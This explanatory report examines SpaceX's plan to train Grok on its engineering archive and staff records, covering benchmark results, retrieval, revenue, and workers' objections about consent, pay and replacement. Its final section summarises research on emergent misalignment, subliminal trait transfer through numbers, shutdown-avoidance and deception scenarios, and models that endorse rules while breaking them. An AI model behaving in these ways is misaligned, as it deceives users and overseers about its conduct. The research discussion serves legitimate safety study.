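| Test | Field | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench 4.0 | Software | 46.3 | 40.4 | 41.7 | 51.8 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software | 71.0 | 65.2 | 72.7 | 70.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Long computer tasks | 37.6 | 20.3 | 37.3 | 57.9 |
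| AA-Briefcase 1.1 | Office projects | 1,657 | 1,546 | 1,487 | 1,678 |
| EEBench | Electrical engineering | 64.0 | 53.0 | 39.4 | 56.4 |
| Harvey Legal Agent Benchmark | Legal work | 19.6 | 15.8 | 2.5 | 6.7 |
| HealthBench Professional | Clinical reasoning | 56.7 | 48.5 | 60.5 | 62.1 |

Grok 4.7 ranked first of the four models in electrical engineering and legal work and second or third in everything else, so it did not exceed all current models. It also cost much less than its rivals, at $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens. Many customers care more about price than about a few points on a test.

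Grok 4.7's lead in electrical engineering, which looks like what Musk promised, is smaller than it first appears. Most of the Grok 4.7 results come from its "extra high" setting, in which the model spends more computation on each problem, while those for Grok 4.6 come from the lower "high" setting. At extra high, Grok 4.6 had already scored 60.0% on EEBench, according to its model card. The gain at the same setting was therefore about four points, not eleven. Opus 5, which is missing from the comparison, had scored 61.6% in August. Deutscher reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6 Astra beat Grok 4.7 on the same test.

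Grok was also good at engineering before Musk's promised data could have had much effect. In August, Grok 4.6 scored 40.9% on CADGenBench, in which a model builds three-dimensional parts from written descriptions, ahead of GPT-5.6 Sol (37.1%) and Opus 5 (36.6%). On PartBench, a test of mechanical design, it was within two points of the best model. The exercises in computer-aided design could explain these results, as could the "high-quality engineering corpora" in its supplemental training. The AI unit did not disclose where those corpora came from. They might include some SpaceX documents, although Musk had assigned the company's data to the larger model.

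To isolate the effect of SpaceX's data, the AI unit would have to train two copies of the same model, one with the data and one without, and test both on the same new problems from outside the company. Developers routinely make this comparison when choosing training data, so the unit may well have the answer. But it published no such comparison with Grok 4.6 or Grok 4.7, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the data contributed, if anything.

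Grok does less well in later independent results. Artificial Analysis's current page for Grok 4.6 gives the model 31 points, against a median of 43 for models at a similar price. The earlier score of 61 almost certainly comes from a different version of the index, so the drop does not mean that Grok got worse. Artificial Analysis has since changed the tests in the index, and its methodology page now lists version 5.0.1. Still, a model that was level with OpenAI's best in August is now below the median for its price, which suggests that any advantage from a particular set of data could disappear quickly.

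### Training on documents or looking them up

SpaceX could instead leave its documents out of Grok's training and let the model search them when somebody asks a question. In this method, called retrieval, software finds the passages most relevant to the question and gives them to the model with the question. Retrieval is attractive for SpaceX's own engineers because the answer can cite the actual test report, a corrected document takes effect at once, and the system can withhold files from people who lack permission to read them.

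The chip designer Nvidia published the best-known test of training a model on a company's internal documents. In *ChipNeMo* (2023), Liu, Ene and colleagues continued training Llama 2, an open model from Meta, on about 24 billion tokens, mostly from Nvidia's own design documents and code. Their largest model beat GPT-4, OpenAI's best at the time, at answering engineers' questions and writing scripts for chip-design software. Letting models look up documents also helped. With that access, a 13-billion-parameter model trained on Nvidia's data did about as well as a model five times larger without that training.

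That result is encouraging for Musk, but it is old, and the models involved were weak by today's standards. Nvidia was also trying to help its own engineers with its own chips, and did not show that the training made a model better at designing anything for anyone else.

Yang, Band and colleagues compared the two methods more directly in *Synthetic Continued Pretraining* (2025), using a small collection of books and articles instead of company files. A model with eight billion parameters answered about 39% of questions about the texts correctly without extra training or retrieval. Further training on the texts themselves did not raise the score, because each fact appeared too few times for the model to learn it. The researchers then had another model rewrite the texts into hundreds of millions of tokens that discussed the same facts from many angles, and training on those raised the score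 to about 56%. Retrieval without extra training reached about 60%, and combining it with training on the rewritten texts reached about 63%.

Looking facts up is hard to improve on, and training a model on an unaltered archive may achieve very little. SpaceX could have Grok rewrite the records in the same way. But if SpaceX only wanted Grok to know what is in the company's files, having it look things up would be cheaper and safer.

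The better reason to train on the archive is to teach skills that carry over to new problems, such as recognising how parts fail. Retrieval can't give these skills to outside customers, because they will never have access to SpaceX's files. Musk is in effect promising such skills when he calls Grok 5 a future engineer, but neither experiment tested for them, and there is less evidence for them than on recalling facts.

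SpaceX has not said how large its archive is, but Nvidia's 24 billion tokens would be less than a quarter of one percent of the text used to train Grok 4.5. A small dataset can still have a large effect if the developer uses it late in training and repeats it, which is the purpose of supplemental training. But too much repetition encourages memorisation and can weaken skills the model learned earlier.

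An archive that goes back to 2002 also contains many errors. Later designs replaced early ones that failed, but the old files are not always marked to show this. These errors would be some of the most valuable material SpaceX has if they were correctly labeled, but without labels they would be mixed in with the corrections and hard to tell apart.

### What SpaceX's AI revenue shows about Grok

Musk predicted at the all-hands that AI would out-earn the rest of SpaceX by September, and this appears to have come true. According to Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Reportedly Told Staff SpaceX Is Falling Behind in AI*, SpaceX's filings show third-quarter AI revenue of $7.6 billion out of $14.60 billion, which leaves $7.0 billion for rockets, satellites and everything else. AI revenue was about three times what it was in the second quarter.

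This success is very weak evidence of Grok's quality, because much of the money came from renting computers to other AI companies. Ehsan's article, which relays a New York Times report of 23 November, gives payments of about $3.1 billion a month from Anthropic and $800 million a month from Google. Those rates can't have applied throughout the third quarter, since together they exceed the $2.5 billion or so that the AI business earned in an average month. But they show clearly that the growth is coming from computer rental. Anthropic rents SpaceX's machines partly to run models that compete with Grok, and it would pay the same however good or bad Grok was.

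In the same article, The New York Times reported that Musk had told staff SpaceX was falling behind in AI, and that it therefore made more money renting out its computers than using them for its own products. In August he reportedly renamed one of the engineers' chat groups "Sell compute because we can't compete", the same month he told the whole company that its work would make Grok better. SpaceX did not comment on the report.

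Musk may have meant the chat name as a joke or a way to provoke engineers, since he likes to do both. He also told staff that revenue per GPU (the type of chip used to train and run AI models) mattered more than test scores, so his point may have been more about money than quality. Still, his private remarks fit the public results. In August, when Grok 4.6 was near the top of the rankings, John Belton, a portfolio manager at Gabelli Funds, had told Axios that he would not say SpaceX had caught up with OpenAI or Anthropic.

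Renting out chips also makes the plan more expensive, because SpaceX could be collecting rent from Anthropic on any chip it uses to train Grok on 25 years of test reports. By Musk's own measure, the archive has to improve Grok enough to earn back that lost rent. SpaceX has reportedly closed its AI companions project and moved engineers from Digital Optimus, a project to build AI workers, to Grok's core abilities. This suggests that Musk still thinks a better Grok is worth paying for.

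### The market for other companies' records

SpaceX has also held informal internal talks about buying customer and operational data from struggling or defunct startups, according to a Bloomberg report of 17 September relayed in *SpaceX weighs buying data from troubled startups to train its AI models* (Constantin, 2026). The talks may not lead to a purchase.

The precedent for this argument was Google's $10 million offer for the records of Spirit, a failed American airline. Another bidder then topped that offer. The archive held 100 million emails and 500 million Microsoft Teams messages, so Google offered less than two cents for each. Bidders evidently want such records, but at that price they don't seem to consider an ordinary company's correspondence very valuable.

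The talks support the claim that AI developers need examples of real work. They also suggest that SpaceX does not expect its own archive to be enough, at least for teaching Grok the sales, accounting and customer service that most businesses would pay an agent to do. They weaken the argument that rivals can't obtain comparable material. Google can buy a defunct company's emails as easily as Musk can, and for most office work those may be as useful as SpaceX's own records, although no rival can buy the data from SpaceX's engine tests.

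## The workers' objections: consent, pay and replacement

AI companies now pay for old emails and chat messages, but the people who wrote them rarely have a say in the sale or get a share of the money. Critics make four objections that also apply to Musk's plan: employees cannot freely refuse, they made the records for another purpose, they are paid only once, and the AI they help train may replace them.

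SpaceX's own staff have said very little in public. Hong, Tech Brew and The Next Web quoted no employee except Musk in their reports on the August meeting. The staff may like the plan, or they may regard it as another loose promise. They may also be wary of speaking out. Hetzner (2022) reported that in June 2022 SpaceX dismissed employees behind an internal letter that asked management to distance the company from Musk. Gwynne Shotwell, the company's president, wrote that the letter had made other staff feel "uncomfortable, intimidated, and bullied". SpaceX therefore presented the dismissals as a defence of colleagues, but they may still deter staff from organising a letter about Grok.

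The critics' case therefore comes mostly from other workplaces, and from people who worked for the AI unit when it was still xAI.

### Whether employees can freely refuse

The fullest statement of the objection is *Spirit Airlines Is Selling Its Workers’ Data. That Can’t Fly* (Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji, 2026), by two lawyers at the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American privacy group. It is about a failed airline, but much of its argument applies to employers in general. Most American employees have no union and work "at will", which means their employer can dismiss them for almost any reason or for none. An employer that asks to use an employee's records also controls that employee's pay and promotion, so a yes is poor evidence that the employee would have agreed if nothing had depended on it.

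Wilneida Negrón of Coworker, a nonprofit that helps workers organise, said that workers with the least power tend to be "testing grounds" for the more intrusive kinds of data collection, according to ABC News' *As workplace surveillance grows, experts say it's good to know the ways* (2026). SpaceX's engineers are not in that group, since other companies would be glad to hire them, but its cleaners and junior clerks may be.

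The AI unit has sometimes asked its staff to help train Grok and sometimes ordered them to. In 2025 it asked employees to record their faces for a project called Skippy, which was meant to help Grok interpret facial expressions. Employees talked in pairs for 15 to 30 minutes, one as a Grok user and the other as the host. The company wanted imperfect footage because a model trained only on very clear video would handle a narrower range of expressions. The consent form limited the recordings to training and promised "not to create a digital version of you", according to Futurism's *Grok's New Face*. Some employees still refused because the form gave the company "perpetual" access to their data, while more than 200 did not opt out, according to *xAI workers balked over training request to help "give Grok a face"*. It is not known how many of those who took part would have liked to refuse.

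That July the company gave its tutors, who train Grok, much less choice. It told a group of them to install Hubstaff, which records screen activity and app and website use, and can track mouse movements and keystrokes during working hours. Tutors without a company computer had until 11 July to put it on their own laptops. People Matters reported that the order caused protests inside the company and at least one resignation. Employers usually buy such software to check hours and productivity, but it captures much the same data that Meta later collected from its employees to train AI.

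A third arrangement is easier to defend. 8VC's *MACROHARD Tutor* reproduces an advertisement for tutors on Macrohard, an AI-worker project. The advertisement listed "comfort with recording audio, video, screen sessions" among the required qualifications. Applicants knew about the recording before they took the job, and the company would pay them to make such data. An engineer who joined SpaceX in 2008 to build rockets made no such choice, and former employees whose files are still in the archive can't resign in protest.

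SpaceX could answer that consent is the wrong test. A company does not ask an engineer's permission before basing a new valve on her old drawing, and hardly anyone thinks it should. She agreed to make drawings for the company, and training Grok is one more use of them. This argument is good for drawings and test results but weaker for recordings of her screen or messages to her friends at work, which reveal much more about her.

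SpaceX could also gauge how its staff feel about the plan by letting them opt out through someone other than their own manager. The number who opted out would be a fair measure of how widely staff share Musk's enthusiasm. If few opted out, Grok would lose very little data.

### Using records for a purpose nobody expected

Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji argue that employees could not have imagined, when they took their jobs, that data collected for those jobs would train AI models. Work messages can show people organising for better pay, discussing a disability or talking about religion and family. Sara Nelson, president of the Association of Flight Attendants, gave emails about medical problems and family emergencies as examples in *AI Oligarchs Are STEALING & SELLING Your Private Work Data*, an interview with Status Coup News (2026). People write these emails because they have to explain an absence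 or find somebody to cover a shift.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of privacy explains why reusing employees' information seems wrong even when nothing secret gets out. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), she argued that the setting in which people share information has norms for its use, and that moving the information to a setting with different norms violates privacy. A patient expects a doctor to pass test results to a specialist but not to an employer. On this account, an employee who tells her manager about a miscarriage has not made that fact available for every use the company later finds.

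Work records also contain information about people who never worked for the company, and permission from every member of staff would not cover them. An email about a family emergency describes a relative, and SpaceX's files presumably include job applicants, suppliers and customers.

Employers can reply that nobody should expect much privacy on a company computer. Hayley Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital privacy group critical of workplace monitoring, agreed that people using work machines should expect some monitoring, ABC News reported. Companies already search old messages for audits and lawsuits, but those searches show a message only to a few people who have a reason to read it, while training puts it into a product that strangers use. The model will not usually repeat the message, but the person who wrote it cannot check.

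A company can also remove names before training. "It's not clear that anonymizing can fully get rid of privacy issues," Tobin-Miyaji said in a passage from Wired that EPIC reposted under the title *AI Companies Really, Really Want to Buy Your Work Files and Emails*. A message without its sender's name might still mention the night shift at an engine test stand and twins born in March. Colleagues would know at once who wrote it, and software might work it out by comparing the message with public posts. To prevent this, the company would also have to delete the mention of the shift or the twins, and make thousands of similar decisions correctly across the archive.

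Promises about staff data don't solve the problem if employees cannot enforce them. Kunkler and Tobin-Miyaji note that if Google promised Spirit not to re-identify employees, the employees could not hold Google to it, because the contract would be between the two companies. Similarly, if SpaceX simply announced limits on how it would use staff data, its employees might have no contract that let them enforce those limits.

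This objection is weak against the plan Musk announced in July, which covered engineering data such as vibration logs. Those contain little about employees' private lives. The objection is much stronger against training on "the sum total of all SpaceX information", though SpaceX could address most of it by leaving out messages and personnel files. Grok would then lose whatever it could have learned from the wrong guesses in those messages.

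### Paying once for work that keeps earning

SpaceX pays an engineer for a failure report in the month she writes it, but she earns nothing more if the report helps Grok win customers for the next ten years.

The best-known proposal for changing this is to treat data as labour. *Should We Treat Data as Labor?* (2018), by the economist Imanol Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues, argues that people who produce data are workers and should share in what it earns. It contrasts this with treating data as capital, a by-product that companies may gather and own, with the profits going to whoever builds something with it. Treating data as capital, the paper argues, hides how much AI depends on ordinary people and gives them little reason to supply better data. Because a few large companies do most of the collecting, they can keep the price at or near zero, so the paper suggests that organisations like trade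 unions bargain for the people who produce data. Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, a co-author of the paper, made the same case in their book *Radical Markets* (2018).

The proposal was mainly about people who use services such as Facebook and Google and receive no wages for the data they provide. The obvious reply is that SpaceX's staff do receive wages. An engineer gets no royalty each time a valve she designed flies, but she also keeps her salary if it fails. Recording people at their jobs need not add to their work either. Fortune (2026) reported that Meta told its employees they could help simply by doing their daily work. Anyone who wants extra pay for data has to explain why training Grok differs from the other ways a company keeps earning from past work.

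One possible difference is scale. A valve design earns money on one rocket, but a model trained on an engineer's way of working could be sold to thousands of other companies, including those that might otherwise have hired her. This gives engineers a reason to worry about replacement as much as about pay.

Shares are a better reply than wages, because their value can rise with Grok's success. SpaceX has long included stock in the pay of many employees. Someone who has held shares since the company was small may have become rich, and has little reason to complain about being paid once. Recent recruits have benefited less. SpaceX raised roughly $75 billion by selling 555.56 million shares in June, according to Hong, or about $135 each. Ehsan reported a price of $133.35 on 23 November, so shares granted at the June price had gained nothing by then.

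Stock is also a poor match for what each person contributes. A technician with few shares may have written thousands of useful test notes, yet gains no more per share from Grok than a recent investor who has written none. Former employees who have sold their shares get nothing from the later use of their records.

As another reward, Musk promised at the all-hands that employees could travel to the Moon or Mars if they wished, The Next Web reported.

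#### What the data sells for

Prices for old work files are low. Google's offer for Spirit's records came to less than two cents a message, even if the entire offer is counted as payment for the messages. *Lawmakers warn Google could expose Spirit Airlines data* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the records also included employment contracts, timecards, and payroll and tax information. An employee who sent 50 messages a day, 250 days a year, would write 125,000 in a decade, worth about $2,000 at Google's price.

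Start-ups that close down get similarly modest sums. Futurism's *Whale Fall* reports that SimpleClosure, which helps them do so, has handled nearly 100 data sales in a year and recovered over $1 million for founders. That is an average of roughly $10,000 a company. Gizmodo, citing Forbes, put the highest prices in the hundreds of thousands of dollars, which implies that most companies got much less than the average. One seller, the captioning firm cielo24, put 13 years of staff jokes, work tickets and emails up for sale when it closed, according to beSpacific's *AI’s New Training Data*.

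The people who wrote the messages don't automatically receive any of this money. Spirit's flight attendants had already lost their jobs, and their union described the proposed sale as "adding insult to injury" (Hong, 2026).

Expert demonstrations cost far more. Mercor, a company that recruits professionals to produce and grade training data, said in October 2025 that it paid them more than $85 an hour on average. At that rate, an expert earns in about 24 hours of work what a decade of messages would sell for. But most of the $85 pays for the expert's time, and SpaceX already pays for its engineers' time. This is why Tech Brew called staff data a cheap way to obtain demonstrations. A fair comparison would use the price an engineer would ask for being recorded during her normal work, but there is no established market for this.

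A similar market exists for consumers on a small scale. The service Verb lets people set a price for data about their shopping and social media use, exclude categories they want to keep private and refuse particular buyers (Axios, *Verb lets you sell your data to AI labs for training*, 2026). Earlier attempts to pay consumers for their data have struggled.

A royalty on old SpaceX messages would therefore probably be too small to be worth arguing about, at least at current prices. But screen recordings would be something new that SpaceX was getting from its staff, and it could offer a bonus to those who agreed. A voluntary scheme would also answer much of the objection about consent, provided that managers did not punish people who declined.

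### Training a replacement

The AI unit has openly tried to build artificial office workers. In August 2025 it announced Macrohard, a project to simulate the work of a software company. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Elon Musk admits xAI ‘wasn’t built right’ as only 2 co-founders remain*, described the goal as an agent that could do anything a white-collar worker can. Sulaiman Ghori, a former xAI engineer, said on a podcast that the company was testing "human emulators" on its own staff. According to eWeek's *Elon Musk’s xAI Is Testing ‘Employees’ That Aren’t Human*, the emulators appeared on organisation charts, and colleagues sometimes dealt with them without realising they were not people. This is one engineer's account, but listing the emulators on the charts suggests that the company saw them as staff rather than tools.

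By March 2026 Macrohard's leader, Toby Pohlen, had left within weeks of his appointment, and the company had reportedly paused the project. It had also suspended a data project with 600 outside workers, and most of Macrohard's engineers had left or changed teams, according to a Business Insider report that Knobloch relayed in *„Macrohard“*. On 11 March, a few hours after that report, Musk announced that Macrohard would continue as a joint project with his car company Tesla, which was developing an agent called Digital Optimus.

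Digital Optimus was to process the last five seconds of video from a computer screen, along with mouse and keyboard actions, and respond in real time. Grok was to interpret the task and direct Digital Optimus. Electrek (2026) pointed out that the reasoning would therefore come from xAI, although Musk had promoted Tesla as a leader in AI.

Ehsan reported in November that Digital Optimus engineers had since been transferred to Grok, which suggests that Digital Optimus has become less of a priority as a separate project. This is little comfort to anyone worried about replacement, because SpaceX still sells Grok Bot for office tasks, and a more capable Grok would make the bot better at replacing office workers.

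An optimistic employer would say that agents will change these jobs without ending them. Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, described a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review it, according to Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data*. Whether this keeps people employed depends on how much more work the company wants done. If each engineer could do three times as much, SpaceX might keep them all and build more rockets, since it has ambitious plans. It is unlikely to want three times as much accounting, so its accountants are at greater risk of losing their jobs than its engineers.

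An employer could also argue that refusing would achieve nothing, because rivals can train agents on other people's records and no single employee's files will determine whether Grok learns to do her job. This is true of one person acting alone, which is a good reason for employees to bargain together. The flight attendants' union is preparing protections that other unions can negotiate, according to Status Coup News.

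There is very little evidence on whether employers record jobs and then cut them. The nearest case is the AI unit's layoff of 500 data annotation workers in September 2025, reported by The Information, about two months after the unit ordered tutors to install Hubstaff tracking software. These workers had been improving Grok, but the company said it wanted fewer generalists and more specialists in fields such as coding, finance and medicine. That suggests it was replacing them with other people rather than with AI. There is also no sign that it used the Hubstaff recordings to automate anything.

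In a second round of cuts in November 2026, the unit laid off around 60 people who worked on Grok's image and video generator, according to The Information's *Elon Musk’s AI Group Guts Grok Video Generation Team*. Nothing reported connects those cuts with recordings of their work.

Better evidence would come from comparing job losses over several years between recorded and unrecorded teams at the same employer. It is too early for that comparison, because Meta started recording its staff only in April 2026 and paused in June.

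Fear of replacement could affect Grok well before any job disappears. Employees who think their notes will train a substitute have a reason to write less down, or to discuss difficult problems in person. SpaceX would then have fewer of the frank technical records that make its archive worth training on, and its engineers would have fewer to consult.

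## Whether training on people's work passes on their values

Workers who fear replacement and Musk, who hopes for a well-behaved Grok, both expect a model to learn a great deal from work records. Grok would need an engineer's knowledge and skill to replace her, and it would also have to pick up something of her character for Musk's argument that it will inherit good values to hold. Free Press Journal described the plan as a push for "human-aligned AI systems", meaning systems that respect the values people intend them to have. Nobody seems to have published a test of whether a model picks up values from the records of a real workforce, but several experiments come fairly close.

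### What a model can learn from work records

Suppose an engineer at a Starlink factory writes to a colleague: "The seal on pump 14 leaks at 90 degrees. I approved it last week and I was wrong, so please stop the other three." A model trained on many messages like this could learn facts, such as the temperature at which the seal fails. It could learn the skill of working out which other pumps have the same fault, or a style of short sentences without excuses. If the engineer also complained about safety inspectors, the model could learn to repeat her opinion of them. It could also learn a tendency to admit mistakes before anyone asks.

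Musk told the staff that Grok would inherit their thoughts and beliefs, which are closest to stated opinions. But his claim about safety depends on Grok inheriting tendencies such as admitting mistakes, because these determine what it does when nobody is checking. A model can copy an engineer's brisk style in a report that hides a fault, or praise honesty and then cheat on a test, so a Grok that sounded like SpaceX's staff and agreed with them about Mars would not necessarily be safer.

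Tendencies are also harder to learn than facts or style, because they have to carry over to situations unlike any in the records. For example, training Grok on the engineer's candour about a pump helps a hospital only if Grok's answers about prescriptions are equally candid.

### How a model imitates many writers

In pre-training, a model improves by predicting text accurately, whoever wrote it. Its training data include careful engineers, liars, novelists and people who write angry posts at two in the morning, and it has to predict them all. To do this well it must pick up clues about who is writing. For a memo that might come from several kinds of writer, an accurate prediction works out as follows, where P means probability and the bar means "given":

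P(next words | memo so far) = the sum, over all kinds of writer, of P(writer | memo so far) × P(next words | writer, memo so far)

Suppose 70% of the memos a company's staff write after a failed test come from cautious writers, who recommend a delay nine times in ten. The other 30% come from hurried writers, who recommend one only twice in ten. With no clue about the writer, a model trained on these memos should predict a recommendation to delay with probability 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.69. If the memo opens with "We can still make Friday", and nine in ten such memos come from hurried writers, the probability falls to 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.27. The model has learned to imitate both kinds of writer without becoming either.

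If the share of memos from cautious writers rose from 70% to 80%, the probability of a delay when there is no clue would still rise from 0.69 to 0.76. Staff records can therefore shift a model's default, but the model can still imitate everyone else.

Post-training then teaches the model to write mostly as one character, the helpful assistant. *On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) points out that fine-tuning can steer a model towards a chosen persona or set of values, so a model need not express the values in its training text. Musk's claim therefore depends on whether staff records change the character post-training produces.

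### Small datasets with broad effects

There is good reason to think that a fairly small amount of data can change that character. *Process for Adapting Language Models to Society (PALMS) with Values-Targeted Datasets* (2021), from OpenAI, reports that fine-tuning on a small, curated set of texts improved a model's behaviour, and that the effect was larger in bigger models. But the researchers chose those texts to express particular values, and nobody wrote SpaceX's test reports for that purpose.

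In a later experiment using technical work, described in *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant giving users code with security holes without warning them. The model then behaved badly in conversations that had nothing to do with code. About a fifth of its answers to a selected set of open questions were misaligned, meaning harmful or contrary to what its developers wanted. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) report in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* that models trained this way can endorse rule by AI, extremist politics and misogyny.

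*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. The effect did not appear when Betley's team trained models on secure code or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

That last result is probably the best evidence for Musk. The teaching material also contained insecure code, so insecure code alone can't explain the change. The models seem to have learned what sort of assistant would put a security hole in someone's program without telling them. Training on careful engineering might make a model better in general, if training on dishonest engineering can make one worse.

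The experiment didn't show that training on secure code improves a model's values, but GPT-4o gave almost no misaligned answers beforehand, so it had little room to improve. The result also suggests a risk in training on SpaceX's archive, since some engineers working to tight deadlines will have hidden problems, and a model could learn from them too.

How far such effects spread depends on the type of work. Askin and colleagues trained models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on bad answers in one of three fields (medicine, finance or sport) and one of four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique or summaries). They tested each model on all twelve combinations. Bad behaviour carried over more easily to a new field than to a new task. If good behaviour spreads in the same way, training on the engineers' honest criticism of designs might help Grok criticise a legal contract honestly, but it would have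 less effect on how Grok talks to a grieving user.

Researchers disagree about how dependable these effects are. *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* (2026) reports that a trained persona often spreads to new situations in a regular pattern. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes emergent misalignment as much more brittle than earlier work implied. In that study, answer length largely explained why a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) reports that open models appear much less prone to emergent misalignment than GPT-4o. Nobody outside SpaceX knows where Grok falls in this range.

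### Beliefs behind everyday remarks

Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) ran the experiment closest to Musk's remark about inheriting beliefs, in *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*. They had GPT-4o write short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus, as someone with a particular belief about themselves, such as that they were incapable. There were about 343 reactions for each belief, and at most 1.2% of them contained a word naming it. They then trained ten open models, with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, on the reactions for one belief at a time.

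The models picked up the beliefs. On a questionnaire about coping, memory and other matters that the training had not covered, they chose the answer that fitted the trained belief 14 to 24 percentage points more often than before. Their behaviour also changed. In three of the models, on factual questions that both versions could answer, the version trained to believe it was incapable answered "I don't know" about three to six times as often as the version trained to believe it was capable.

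So a few hundred offhand remarks can pass on a belief that none of them states. The effect was weaker, but still present, when the researchers presented the remarks as someone else's. In Llama-3.1-8B, a small model from Meta, the average shift was 22.0 points when the remarks were the model's own replies, 16.5 when they were the thoughts of a person called Sam, and 11.2 when they were examples on a therapy worksheet. An engineer's messages would reach Grok as someone else's words, so we should expect a weaker effect.

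The conditions were unusually favourable, though, because every remark in a training set came from the same belief. When Wu and colleagues replaced some of the remarks with ones from a different belief, the effect weakened more than when the replacements were neutral. SpaceX's staff disagree about many things. Grok might still pick up a belief that nearly all of them share, perhaps that a test counts for more than an opinion, while most of their other beliefs would tend to cancel out. The beliefs in the experiment were also about the self and, as far as the researchers could tell, had no effect on the models' ethics. The models still refused 94–100% of harmful requests, whichever belief they had learned.

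Older work with real people's opinions and texts is less encouraging. *On the steerability of large language models toward data-driven personas* (2023) describes fine-tuning on individuals' opinions and warns that a model could reflect "and even intensify" their biases. In *The Echoes of Multilinguality* (2024), fine-tuning a small model on translations of the Bible and the Quran changed the cultural values it expressed, but they remained a poor match for those of real people in different countries. Both studies used weak models, but they show that a model can learn something from people's text without coming to share their values.

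### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Values could also pass through data that don't express them, such as columns of test readings. Cloud and colleagues (2025) showed that something like this can happen between AI models, and called it subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) describe the method in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*. The researchers instruct one model, the teacher, to love cats and have it continue lists of random numbers. They remove everything except the numbers from its output and fine-tune a second model, the student, on what is left. When they ask the student for its favourite animal, it often says the cat.

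Cloud's team found the effect in GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the open model Qwen2.5-7B. Askin and colleagues note that students have also picked up misalignment from numbers, code or written reasoning. The effect generally requires the teacher and the student to start from the same base model. Their parameters are then so similar that adjusting the student to produce numbers more like the teacher's can also make its preferences more like the teacher's.

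Nief and colleagues found the effect fragile. In one of their tests, training raised the share of answers that named the wolf from 9% to 50%, but only to 20% or less when the student's standing instructions differed from those used in training. The effect also disappeared when the researchers trained all the model's parameters instead of using LoRA, which needs less computing power and trains a small add-on while leaving those parameters unchanged. Askin and colleagues transferred misalignment in several ways, but they also used LoRA.

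Subliminal learning would not help Musk pass engineers' values to Grok, because engineers do not share a base model with it. Their values can reach Grok only through what their records express. Subliminal learning matters more if SpaceX has an AI model rewrite the archive before training, which it might do to help Grok remember the contents. SpaceXAI says it already generates synthetic data with its own models, including Grok 4.3. If one of those models shared a base with the new Grok, it could pass on its own traits along with the engineers' facts.

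### Text about AI and text by people

Text about how AI systems behave seems to influence a model's behavior more directly. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained a set of models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, each on about 550 billion tokens. The models differed only in their training text about AI. For one model, the researchers added synthetic documents, about 1% of the data, in which AI systems faced a high-stakes choice and behaved well. They then tested the models on thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving people or avoiding shutdown.

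The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model with the added documents did so 9% of the time. On scenarios that the documents had not covered, the rates were 40% and 6%. After both models had the same post-training and were told to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the other model.

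This is good evidence that text from early in training can influence the finished model. But the models were small, the questions offered only two answers, and the post-training did not include the long reinforcement learning that Grok goes through.

The added documents were also about AI systems, and the tests told the models that they were AI assistants. Most of SpaceX's archive is about people and machines. A test report from 2010, for example, contains nothing about how an AI should behave. Grok might take the engineers' conduct as a guide to its own, but Tice and colleagues did not test whether a model would do this. If their result applies to Grok, the company might do better to write new documents in which Grok handles cases from the archive as a conscientious engineer would.

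One result should reassure anyone worried about bad examples in the archive. Tice and colleagues trained another model with added documents about AI behaving badly. It chose the misaligned action 51% of the time before post-training, but did better than the ordinary model afterwards. They suggest that a model that has seen bad behaviour early may be easier to train out of it. But when they added such documents late in training, the harm lasted.

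### Whether later training undoes the lesson

The best test of whether values survive later training is also set in a workplace, though an invented one. In *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026) had models act as clerks who assign crews to trading voyages. A clerk can follow a charter of fair rules or pick the cheapest crew. The researchers trained GLM-4.5-Air, an open model with about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about clerks who follow the charter. They then fine-tuned it on 8,192 sample assignments in which following the charter also meant choosing the cheapest crew.

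When following the charter later conflicted with choosing the cheapest crew, the model followed the charter 90% of the time. Baines and colleagues then repeated the fine-tuning with 164 of the examples, or 2%, changed to choose the cheapest crew even when this broke the charter. This model followed the charter only 13% of the time, although in conversation it recited and endorsed the rules about as often as before. It was also easy to reverse the behaviour of a model trained to seek profit, so the result doesn't just reflect a natural tendency to favour money.

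This is the most damaging result for Musk's argument. Suppose SpaceX's records teach Grok to put safety before the schedule, and the AI unit then uses reinforcement learning to train it to finish customers' tasks. If cutting corners earns a higher score in a small share of those tasks, Grok could still talk like a careful engineer while cutting them. In a related test on a different model, documents about the charter raised charter-following by 34% when the later training consisted of examples to copy, but by only 8% when it was reinforcement learning without written reasoning.

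Baines and colleagues also found that, after fine-tuning on examples that covered only five of the charter's seven rules, GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time, against 19% for a model that had never read about the charter. Much of that gain disappeared when the researchers replaced documents showing clerks obeying those two rules with documents that only described the charter. Work records mostly show people doing things, so they may teach conduct better than a company's statement of its values would.

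Large developers have reported mixed results with similar methods. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that the benefits of training on documents about Claude's constitution can last through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that such effects tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) notes more generally that later fine-tuning can degrade or overwrite safe behaviour from earlier training.

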